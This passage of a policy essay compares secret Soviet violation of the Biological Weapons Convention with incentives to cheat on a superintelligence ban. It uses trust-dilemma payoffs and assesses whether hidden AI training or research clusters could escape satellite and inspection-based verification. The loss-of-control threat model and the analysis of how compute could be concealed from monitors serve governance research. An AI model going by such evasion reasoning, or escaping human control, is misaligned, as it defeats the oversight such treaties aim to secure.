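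In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents that Russia used to support the charge. Her office said they showed longstanding American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, where researchers handle pathogens, some of them dangerous, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. A week later General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called the documents further proof that Kyiv had broken the Convention and said Moscow would pursue the matter in international forums, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026). He also alleged a Ukrainian project to spread anthrax, with sites in seven cities, but Lenta.ru printed no evidence for it.

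Raymond (2026) rejected the story in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for an Irish news site. The Convention permits and even encourages funding research on pathogens for peaceful purposes, but it bans developing weapons. Funding for 120 laboratories is evidence of research, not of weapons development. To show the laboratories were developing weapons, Russia would need an insider like Pasechnik or a document that revealed the work's purpose, and it has produced neither in a form that persuaded the Security Council.

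Russian officials kept up the campaign through the autumn. Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026) reports that in September the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said several countries were doing military biological work abroad under the pretext of peaceful cooperation. The same page links to a June story in which a former CIA analyst claims that the Ukrainian laboratories were making agents against ethnic Russians. This fear is old, since Soviet officers could have read about "ethnic weapons" in an American army journal in 1970. In October Russia and 17 other states asked Guterres to review the procedure by which the secretary-general investigates alleged chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The General Assembly endorsed this procedure in the 1980s. It does roughly what the British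 draft of 1969 had proposed, and it is one of the few tools that the Security Council veto cannot block.

### What Washington and London kept

Russian accusers can point to two real episodes. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom, despite President Nixon's 1970 order to destroy toxin weapons. A middle-ranking CIA scientist testified that keeping the poison was his own decision. President Gerald Ford was therefore wrong when he said in January 1975 that the United States had already destroyed its entire stockpile, although he presumably didn't know it.

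This breached Nixon's order more clearly than it breached the Convention, whose deadline for destroying stocks was not until that December. The eleven grams were enough to kill many people, but they were very little compared with the Soviet stocks.

The two secrets also came out differently. Within months of the Convention taking effect, the CIA's own staff had reported the toxin and a Senate committee had held televised hearings on it. Soviet scientists had no such committee to go to, and the first senior one to talk had to leave the country to do so.

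The other episode is more awkward for Washington. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent, to see how it would perform. The Pentagon had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had run it with harmless organisms. The Pentagon was also planning to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it.

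The government said that all three were defensive, which is probably true. But Article I allows agents for protective purposes, while its ban on weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents for hostile purposes" contains no such exception. Lawyers disagreed about whether a copy built for study counts as a weapon. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly reports that the parties had agreed to exchange since 1986. Soviet designers seem to have copied their bomblet from American plans, so the CIA may have been reproducing a design that was originally American.

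A foreign observer in 2001 would have had trouble telling these projects from the start of an offensive program, since Biopreparat's closed legend had also been that it was secretly working on defence. The protocol would have required the United States to declare its biodefence work, so critics suspected that the projects were one reason it rejected the protocol. Mahley's worry about exposing defence secrets evidently covered work of this kind, though Washington had other objections too.

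Britain had ended its offensive program in the 1950s, long before it proposed the ban, and nothing comparable has come out about it. Neither country has faced an outside check that would settle whether it has kept to the ban. The American government reports on its own compliance, and the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) gives American conduct about four of its 51 pages, for all arms agreements together. Still, the known American lapses involved small quantities and small teams, and nobody has found an American or British counterpart to Biopreparat.

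### Whether hiding the program honoured the norm

Soviet leaders sacrificed a good deal of deterrence and scientific progress to keep the program secret. Many scholars of international norms would see this sacrifice as a concession to the ban. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that a breach does not by itself refute a norm, and that one has to look at how the violator explains it and how others respond. Ford made a practical version of this argument in his speech, counting it as a success that "possessors do not seek to advertise their capabilities". He thought the drawback was that wanting deniability pushes them towards weapons that are harder to trace.

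In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), Stephen Krasner argued that rulers have endorsed the principles of sovereignty for centuries and broken them whenever power and interest pointed the other way. He was not writing about biological weapons, but the Soviet case fits his account easily. Signing the ban earned the Soviet Union goodwill during détente, and hiding the weapons program protected that goodwill. The secrecy shows that Soviet leaders feared getting caught, but it tells us little about whether they thought the weapons were wrong.

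Moscow would have lied under either account, so its lying is not evidence for one over the other. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) suggests a better test. She studied what American leaders said in private when they considered using nuclear weapons, and looked for objections that went beyond military disadvantage or fear of retaliation. The equivalent in Moscow would be a member of the Politburo or the General Staff objecting that the program was wrong or that the country had given its word, and not just that somebody might find out.

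Nobody has found such a remark. Katayev's papers show that the Politburo worried about foreign inspectors in 1986 and that officials quarrelled in 1990 over what to disclose. Shevardnadze later called lying "unproductive", which is a complaint about results. The evidence about the Soviet leadership therefore favours Krasner, although the documents from 1971 are still secret and might contain an argument historians don't know about.

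The norm does seem to have had some hold on the people lower down who did the work, though their superiors found ways around it. The KGB lectured scientists in secret laboratories about American cheating, including some who already knew that their work was offensive. Security can explain why the state deceived outsiders, but not why it needed to justify the program to insiders. The most likely reason is that some of them would otherwise have minded. Pasechnik spoke of disgust, and Alibek says he left once he stopped believing that the Americans had a program.

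Secrecy alone is poor evidence that the treaty or the taboo influenced the Soviet state, because the state hid many lawful things. It had also kept its germ weapons program secret since 1928, long before the treaty. Nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison. The state guarded them closely but also paraded them through Red Square, while it guarded biological weapons more strictly and never showed them. Part of the difference must come from the treaty and the older taboo, and part from the military value of surprise.

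The Soviet Union thoroughly broke the ban on possessing biological weapons, but there is no good evidence that it broke the taboo on using them in war after 1972. This is consistent with a strong taboo, but the Soviet Union never fought the sort of war it had built the weapons for, so the taboo was never tested. The mobilisation plants suggest that the planners, at least, did not find use unthinkable.

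The breach doesn't seem to have spread to other countries. In the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a count of 44 states suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program, three only considered one and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had stopped by the time they joined the Convention. Norms may partly explain these low numbers, but the weapons are also difficult to make and of doubtful military use, as Nixon's advisers thought, so many governments would probably have left them alone anyway. Better evidence for the norm is that no government exposed as a violator has claimed a right to biological weapons. Moscow admitted its program and then denied it, but has never defended it. Michelle Bentley, a specialist in international relations, argues in the same collection that policymakers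 have neglected the taboo and should build it into formal policy.

### Iraq and the unequal price of cheating

A taboo could also be hierarchical, binding weak states and exempting great powers. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), showed that ideas about who counts as civilised helped to shape the ban on poison gas, and that rich countries later came to call gas the poor man's bomb. Meselson's worry about showing poorer countries a cheap weapon reflects some of the same hierarchy in the biological ban.

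Iraq is the obvious comparison, because inspectors were investigating its program in the same years as the visits to Russia. David Kelly took part in both.

| Matter | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the Convention | Party and depositary from 1975 | Signed in 1972, ratified in 1991 |
| Access for inspectors | Negotiated, with military sites excluded in practice | Imposed by the Security Council |
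| Insider whose defection mattered most | Pasechnik, 1989 | Hussein Kamel, 1995 |
| Main plants | Some converted or dismantled with Western aid | Inspectors demolished the largest in 1996 |
| What followed | Private protests, then aid | Sanctions, air strikes in 1998, invasion in 2003 |

Iraq's program was far smaller than Moscow's, and its work before 1991 was arguably less of a breach, because Iraq had signed the Convention but not yet ratified it. Yet Iraq faced much harsher consequences. In 1996, inspectors blew up Iraq's main germ weapons plant, while US Secretary of State Warren Christopher never answered a letter from Russian Foreign Minister Yevgeny Primakov about the Russian visits. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because they said it still had biological weapons, but they found none.

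This is an imperfect test, though. The inspections were a condition of the ceasefire after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war, rather than a measure to enforce the Convention. Earlier, when Iraq used gas, also a forbidden weapon, against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s, Western governments that preferred Iraq to Iran did very little.

South Africa's case weakens the simple version of the theory. South Africa was a party to the Convention and ran a secret chemical and biological program in the 1980s and early 1990s. The American and British governments found out and protested privately in 1994, much as they had in Moscow, and South Africa suffered no sanctions for the program. A middling power with no veto therefore got the same discreet treatment as a superpower. In both cases, Washington and London badly wanted the government's political transition to succeed.

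Governments may also protest privately for reasons unrelated to rank. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson showed that governments sometimes help a rival keep a secret because publicity would force them to escalate. During the Korean War, American officials knew that Soviet pilots were flying against them and said nothing. Carson and Allison Carnegie later argued that exposing a violation can damage a treaty by convincing other members that cheating is common. Bush and Thatcher's public silence in 1990 fits this reasoning fairly well, though a wish to protect Gorbachev would be enough to explain it.

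Moscow's Security Council veto mattered mostly as a possibility. Nobody ever brought the Soviet program to the Council, so Moscow never had to use it. Even without a veto, it is unclear what the Council could have done to a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, another contributor to the collection that includes Bentley's essay, notes that penalties hurt the victim and the wider world as well as the violator. That harm is much greater when the violator is a nuclear power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers bound by an AI treaty without means of enforcement would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Moscow's reputation suffered over Sverdlovsk, but never enough to make it end the program.

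So enforcement was plainly unequal, and differences in power and the accusers' other aims at the time explain much of the inequality. The taboo itself seems to distinguish less between strong and weak states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty openly lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and they don't hide them. Soviet leaders claimed no such right to germ weapons, even in private talks with Americans who already knew about the program. Weaker states still expect unequal treatment. In August 2026, when the working group in Geneva discussed verification, India asked for wording to ensure that any arrangement would apply to all parties equally and without discrimination.

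## Whether great powers would have reason to cheat on a superintelligence ban

No great power has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, so none has yet made a promise that it could secretly break. As of December 2026, the calls for a ban have come from researchers, public figures and members of the public. The US and Chinese governments have gone no further than talks and guardrails.

### Who wants a ban and who wants limits

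In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would impose such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff think AI development on its present course is likely to end in human extinction.

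Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could produce more capable systems under the same ceiling. No one could keep more than a small cluster of AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

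OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something weaker than a ban on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they are proposing conditions on a technology their company intends to keep developing.

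A week earlier, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres had asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Xinhua's accounts, he did not ask for a ban in either speech, though such a framework could one day include one.

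President Donald Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", so news from Washington is easy to misread. After he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. These agreements do not concern a ban on AI that far exceeds human ability.

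Trump has opposed strict limits. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said he would not allow regulation to "control and stifle" it, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) by IANS, an Indian news agency. IANS quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, but Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, quote him as opposing "globalist" efforts, which would be a more direct rejection of a treaty.

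The next day he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described only one guardrail, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. That restricts how armies use AI but doesn't limit how capable it may become. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

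Beijing sounds more favourable to international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In July he had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". The remark, reported in PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, was aimed partly at American restrictions on technology exports. In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. The analyst Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in an outlet of such authority, jacquesthibs reports. Moscow's thinking is unclear, according to an essay by James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, for CEPA, a Washington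 think tank.

### The exchange over the Red Lines call

The announcement of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile powers could cooperate even at the height of the Cold War. A reader replied online that the Convention was a bad example, because it had no verification and the Soviet Union had lied about its program while expanding it. One of the organisers answered that they knew of the problem and had mentioned enforcement and verification in their text for that reason. The organiser suggested an inspectorate for AI companies, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, and offered to look into adding a caveat.

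The organisers had a point, since two hostile powers did negotiate and sign the Convention, which is evidence that rivals can agree on a text. The Soviet breach suggests that such an agreement may not be enough to prevent cheating.

The reader was right about the breach but relied on a blog post that gets the order of events wrong. The post puts the start of the Soviet expansion immediately after the signing, but Leitenberg found that the Central Committee approved it some months before. If the committee had approved it afterwards, Moscow might have cheated because the treaty had no inspections. Since Soviet leaders had already decided to expand the program, inspectors would have had to expose it or give those leaders a reason to change their minds.

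The organiser's answer also dealt only with catching violators, not with how much a government would want to violate a superintelligence ban.

### The argument that a race is a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a well-informed government would have little reason to cheat. They start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, understand what is at stake, and care above all about their own survival.

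On those assumptions, they argue, racing is dangerous even for the leading state. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat the world's armies. That risk would be unusually high, because only a very sudden jump in ability would give one state a decisive lead, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a handful of people the same advantage over their own country that the country had over others, which would make a coup much easier.

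Katzke and Futerman think the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which a state cheats only if it thinks its rival is cheating. Mutual restraint and mutual cheating are both stable in a trust dilemma, and which one comes about depends on what each side believes about the other. Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat even though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

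They don't think public promises would be enough to create that trust. A government that breaks its word loses credibility, but that loss matters little if it thinks its survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which doesn't reduce the rewards for cheating but lets each side see what the other is doing.

### A worked example

Suppose two states have signed a ban, and one of them ranks the possible outcomes as follows. Higher numbers are better for that state.

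| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 4 | 0 |
| State cheats | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, because the best outcome is mutual restraint and the worst is to comply while the rival cheats. Let p be the chance that the rival complies. On average, complying is worth 4p and cheating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3.

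If the state is 90 per cent sure that its rival will keep to the ban, complying is worth 3.6 and cheating 2.9. If it thinks the odds are even, complying is worth 2 and cheating 2.5. So a government may prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and still break the ban because it doubts that its rival will comply.

If the state's leader is confident that superintelligence can be controlled, and so values cheating alone at 5, cheating is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival has stopped no longer helps, because the leader would then expect to win the race by cheating.

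Such a leader would have to put the chance of control above 80 per cent for cheating to be the better choice whatever the other side does. This assumes that cheating alone is worth 5 if control succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that the other values in the table stay the same. At a 60 per cent chance of control, cheating alone is worth 3, as in the table. At 80 per cent it is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint.

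In an illustration by Katzke and Futerman, the United States is 90 per cent confident of controlling superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

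Their sample payoffs for the trust dilemma are far more encouraging. A state gets 10 if both comply, 2 if it alone cheats, 1 if both cheat and 0 if only its rival cheats. The printed table fits their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first. With these numbers, a state should comply if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect.

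The required trust differs so much because the illustration leaves out most of the dangers they describe. If building also carried a 15 per cent risk of a disastrous war, the total risk would be over 23 per cent and the United States would do better to wait. But their conclusion depends on governments agreeing that a race is that dangerous. They write that the trust required is always less than certainty, but this holds only if leaders prefer mutual restraint to cheating while the other side complies.

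### How the Soviet decision fits the model

A trust dilemma goes wrong when one side has false beliefs about the other, and both the KGB's briefings and the American double agent had spread such beliefs in Moscow. A leader who held them would have put p near zero and concluded that the Soviet Union had to cheat as well.

Nixon's unilateral renunciation was also about as strong a signal of restraint as a government can give. In a trust dilemma, it should have made Soviet restraint more attractive, yet the Central Committee approved the expansion about two years later. Perhaps its members did not believe him. Or perhaps the decision-makers preferred an advantage over the Americans to mutual restraint, in which case believing him would have encouraged them to expand the program.

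The model also treats each state as one player with one set of preferences, but Soviet officials had their own. General Smirnov's critics wanted to close his program, so he would have lost his directorate under mutual restraint. If he valued restraint at 1 and a larger program at 3 regardless of what the Americans did, even complete trust in them would not have made him comply. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which American compliance would not have provided.

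A superintelligence ban would create people in Smirnov's position in several countries. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency was already testing Anthropic's AI model Mythos in May 2026. The American and Chinese governments were both examining what the most advanced models could do in cyberattacks. An agency that had come to depend on such tools might lose from a ban even if its country gained.

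Companies would have similar interests. Finke expects firms with a stake in advanced AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. That would be lawful, but the same firms would also advise governments on how strictly to interpret the ban.

Katzke and Futerman assume states are well informed, but Brezhnev left military questions to others. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that governments could build trust partly by showing each other that they are reliably rational. Brezhnev might have persuaded Nixon of his good sense without revealing what the General Staff was doing.

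AI gets far more attention from heads of government, and Trump and Xi discussed it at meetings in September and November 2026. A leader today could hardly be unaware of the whole subject. But once a treaty had banned part of the work, a government that continued that part would have to hide it, and far fewer people could question it.

The United States and China already distrust each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the rivals risk driving humanity "off a cliff". Not all the accusations are imaginary. Axios lists an American charge that China was copying AI models on an industrial scale, and Anthropic's charge that Beijing had used the company's model Claude in a spying campaign against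 about 30 organisations. Neither act would breach a ban on superintelligence, but a government that believed the charges would find it harder to put p above 2/3.

### What an uncontrolled system would do to the cheater

Supporters of a ban can reply that a state that cheated would endanger itself. Germ weapons also endanger their owners, but mostly when they are used. Lewis thinks they are just as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. The Soviet Union made and stored them for decades, and even the Sverdlovsk leak did not threaten the state. A superintelligence, by contrast, might be dangerous as soon as its builders ran it, even if no one meant to use it as a weapon.

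A leader who believes that any attempt to build superintelligence would end in disaster for everyone would assign a value of 0 to every outcome except mutual restraint. That leader would see no gain in cheating, and no reason to join the race even after learning that the rival had started. If governments came to see superintelligence this way, they would have less reason to cheat on a ban than Soviet leaders had to cheat on the Convention.

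The reply is good, but it applies only to leaders who think control would probably fail. People who think it merely might fail can persuade themselves to go ahead. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. People in a trust dilemma reason this way when they no longer trust the others to hold back, and a government could too.

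### What inspections could change

Mutual verification could at least correct false beliefs. Alibek had worked on the weapons because he feared the Americans, and the 1991 tour of former American sites changed his mind. The tour had much less effect on officials who had other reasons to keep the program.

Inspections could also make cheating less rewarding, even for a leader who is confident of control. Suppose that each side has a 50% chance of catching the other's cheating early enough to start building as well, in which case both get 2. For the leader who values undetected cheating at 5, cheating on a rival who complies is now worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. A state that complies while its rival cheats gets an average of 1 instead of 0. If p is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 3p + 1 and cheating 1.5p + 2, so the leader should comply if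 p is at least 2/3. If the chance of catching a cheat falls below one in three, the leader does better by cheating even when the rival is certain to comply.

The risk of getting caught deters cheating only if the cheater would suffer for it. The Soviet Union would have suffered very little, because the United States and Britain had no wish to restart their own programs and did not impose any serious penalty. A state that discovered a secret superintelligence project would have a much stronger reason to resume its own work, but it might not be able to catch up. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, China would have more trouble responding to an American breach than the United States would have responding to a Chinese one.

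States may also refuse inspections for fear of what else the inspectors would learn. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists who blame this fear for the rarity of arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it becomes less secure. Katzke and Futerman think the problem would be manageable for superintelligence if states kept the computers that train new systems separate from those that run military AI. But they are pessimistic about controlling AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

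### The money at stake

Complying with the Convention cost the Soviet economy almost nothing, since nobody could sell germ weapons and the treaty allowed vaccines and fermentation plants. A superintelligence ban would be expensive. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, and hurt industry and financial markets.

Their ceiling is lower than the amount of computation used to train some models that companies had released by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted amount to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using both, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was the most significant factor in medium-term competitiveness and growth. "You snooze,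 you lose," she added, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach. A government that heard this from the IMF might quietly let its companies slightly exceed the limit, and might not consider that cheating.

Katzke and Futerman reply that no economy depends on superintelligence, because nobody has built it, so states could give it up and keep ordinary AI. This argument was more persuasive when they wrote it in December 2024. jacquesthibs reports that Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If companies move towards superintelligence by improving the products they already sell, a ban has to stop some profitable work well before anyone builds superintelligence.

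Trade might also give governments a reason to comply. Finke points out that a good reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI keep trading with those without it, though he is unsure they would.

### The fear of being left behind

Nixon could accept the risk of being cheated because he could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In the example, this raises the value of being cheated from 0 to 3. Complying is then better whatever the rival does, which helps explain why the United States signed a ban that had no inspections.

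If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, being cheated would be ruinous. Lowering the payoff for being cheated from 0 to −4 raises the trust a state needs in order to comply from 2/3 to 6/7. The same power also makes cheating more attractive to an ambitious state. The Soviet program offered no comparable advantage, since its weapons could not reach most of the United States.

But such an advantage is not certain. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would exist only if progress were very sudden, because with gradual progress rivals would keep up or interfere. Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a race by the American government for dominance carries a high risk of both war and loss of control. They also describe a world in which states slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Such threats would reduce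 the rewards of cheating, provided that rivals could find and reach the project, but Barnett and Scher worry that the threats could also lead to escalation.

A government that wanted a decisive lead would probably not leave the treaty openly, just as Soviet leaders never used the Convention's exit clause. Finke recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to put up a leading data centre. The other parties could then respond before the departing state got far.

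### Disagreement over whether the danger is real

Whether leaders are tempted to cheat depends above all on whether they think superintelligence can be controlled, and they disagree about that. *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Trump played down the risks of AI in September 2026 and Guterres then warned about them. Lewis argues that agreements require the parties to see a shared threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing, and he calls demands for a treaty premature. The *Qiushi* article has since weakened his case a little, though a government can publish such a warning and still expect to manage the danger.

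Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate to hold the United States back. In talks on conventional arms, he says, Chinese diplomats always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and left out their own. This bad faith would differ from the Soviet kind, because a state could comply fully with a treaty it had drafted to its own advantage.

In 1972, nobody doubted that anthrax could kill, but there were doubts about whether germ weapons were useful, and these made the ban easier for Washington to accept. Doubts about the danger of superintelligence make a ban harder to accept, because a leader who thinks the warnings are exaggerated sees mostly a valuable technology that a rival might get first. Researchers have not settled how dangerous it would be, so a leader could find serious experts to support either view. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents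 from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Many of the people who know most about controlling such systems work for the companies that build them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that some executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Brezhnev's Politburo had a similar problem with biology, because one of its advisers, Ovchinnikov, wanted the program.

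## Whether a secret superintelligence project could stay hidden

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program in buildings that foreigners could photograph, but the photographs could not show what the buildings were for. A secret superintelligence project would probably give off stronger physical signs, at least while it was training large models, because training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Research into better methods needs far less equipment and would be almost invisible to outsiders.

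### The footprint of training

Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could find more. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden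 cluster.

Satellites can find the larger sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A facility a tenth that size has cooling like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one a hundredth that size has no distinctive features on the outside. A program for recognising data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

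How much this matters depends on how much computation a dangerous system would need. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100 chips about two years. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ceiling at 10^27. Scaling up the 16-chip calculation gives a rough idea of what larger clusters could do, if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

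| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | Seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually findable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Nothing distinctive |

Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. If it took 10^27 or more, a secret project would need either a site that satellites can find or several years. If 10^24 were enough, a cluster that satellites might well miss could finish in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling at 10^24 as a precaution, and companies had already trained models above it by 2025 without producing a superintelligence.

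### The smaller footprint of research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". The draft treaty's chip rules would allow them, since anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so only the treaty's separate ban on research would make the work illegal.

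However, such a laboratory, confined to small clusters, might have plenty of ideas without learning which ones work at larger scales. People in the industry report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. To find out which ideas work, the laboratory would have to use more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

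The Soviet program's research was also easier to hide than its production and testing. Institutes of the Academy of Sciences could do research for the program while publishing ordinary papers, but production required large plants, and open-air testing required an island. Western analysts knew about the island decades before they understood the research.

### What satellites would leave unsettled

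American analysts apparently needed émigrés' reports to make sense of their satellite images of Sverdlovsk. An image of a large data centre would be easier to interpret, because few other buildings need so much cooling. But it would not show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running existing ones for customers, which the draft treaty allows.

Inspectors would need access to a data centre to find out whether it was hosting a secret superintelligence project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort and new monitoring hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also hopeful, but warn that states could probably get around the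 technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Close monitoring might take millions of sensors. Until the technology is ready, inspectors could insist that a site switch off any chips they cannot check, which would be reliable but expensive for the owner.

All of this applies to sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first at finding sites they don't know about. They could not rule out that a state trying to conceal a cluster could hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They note that their 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

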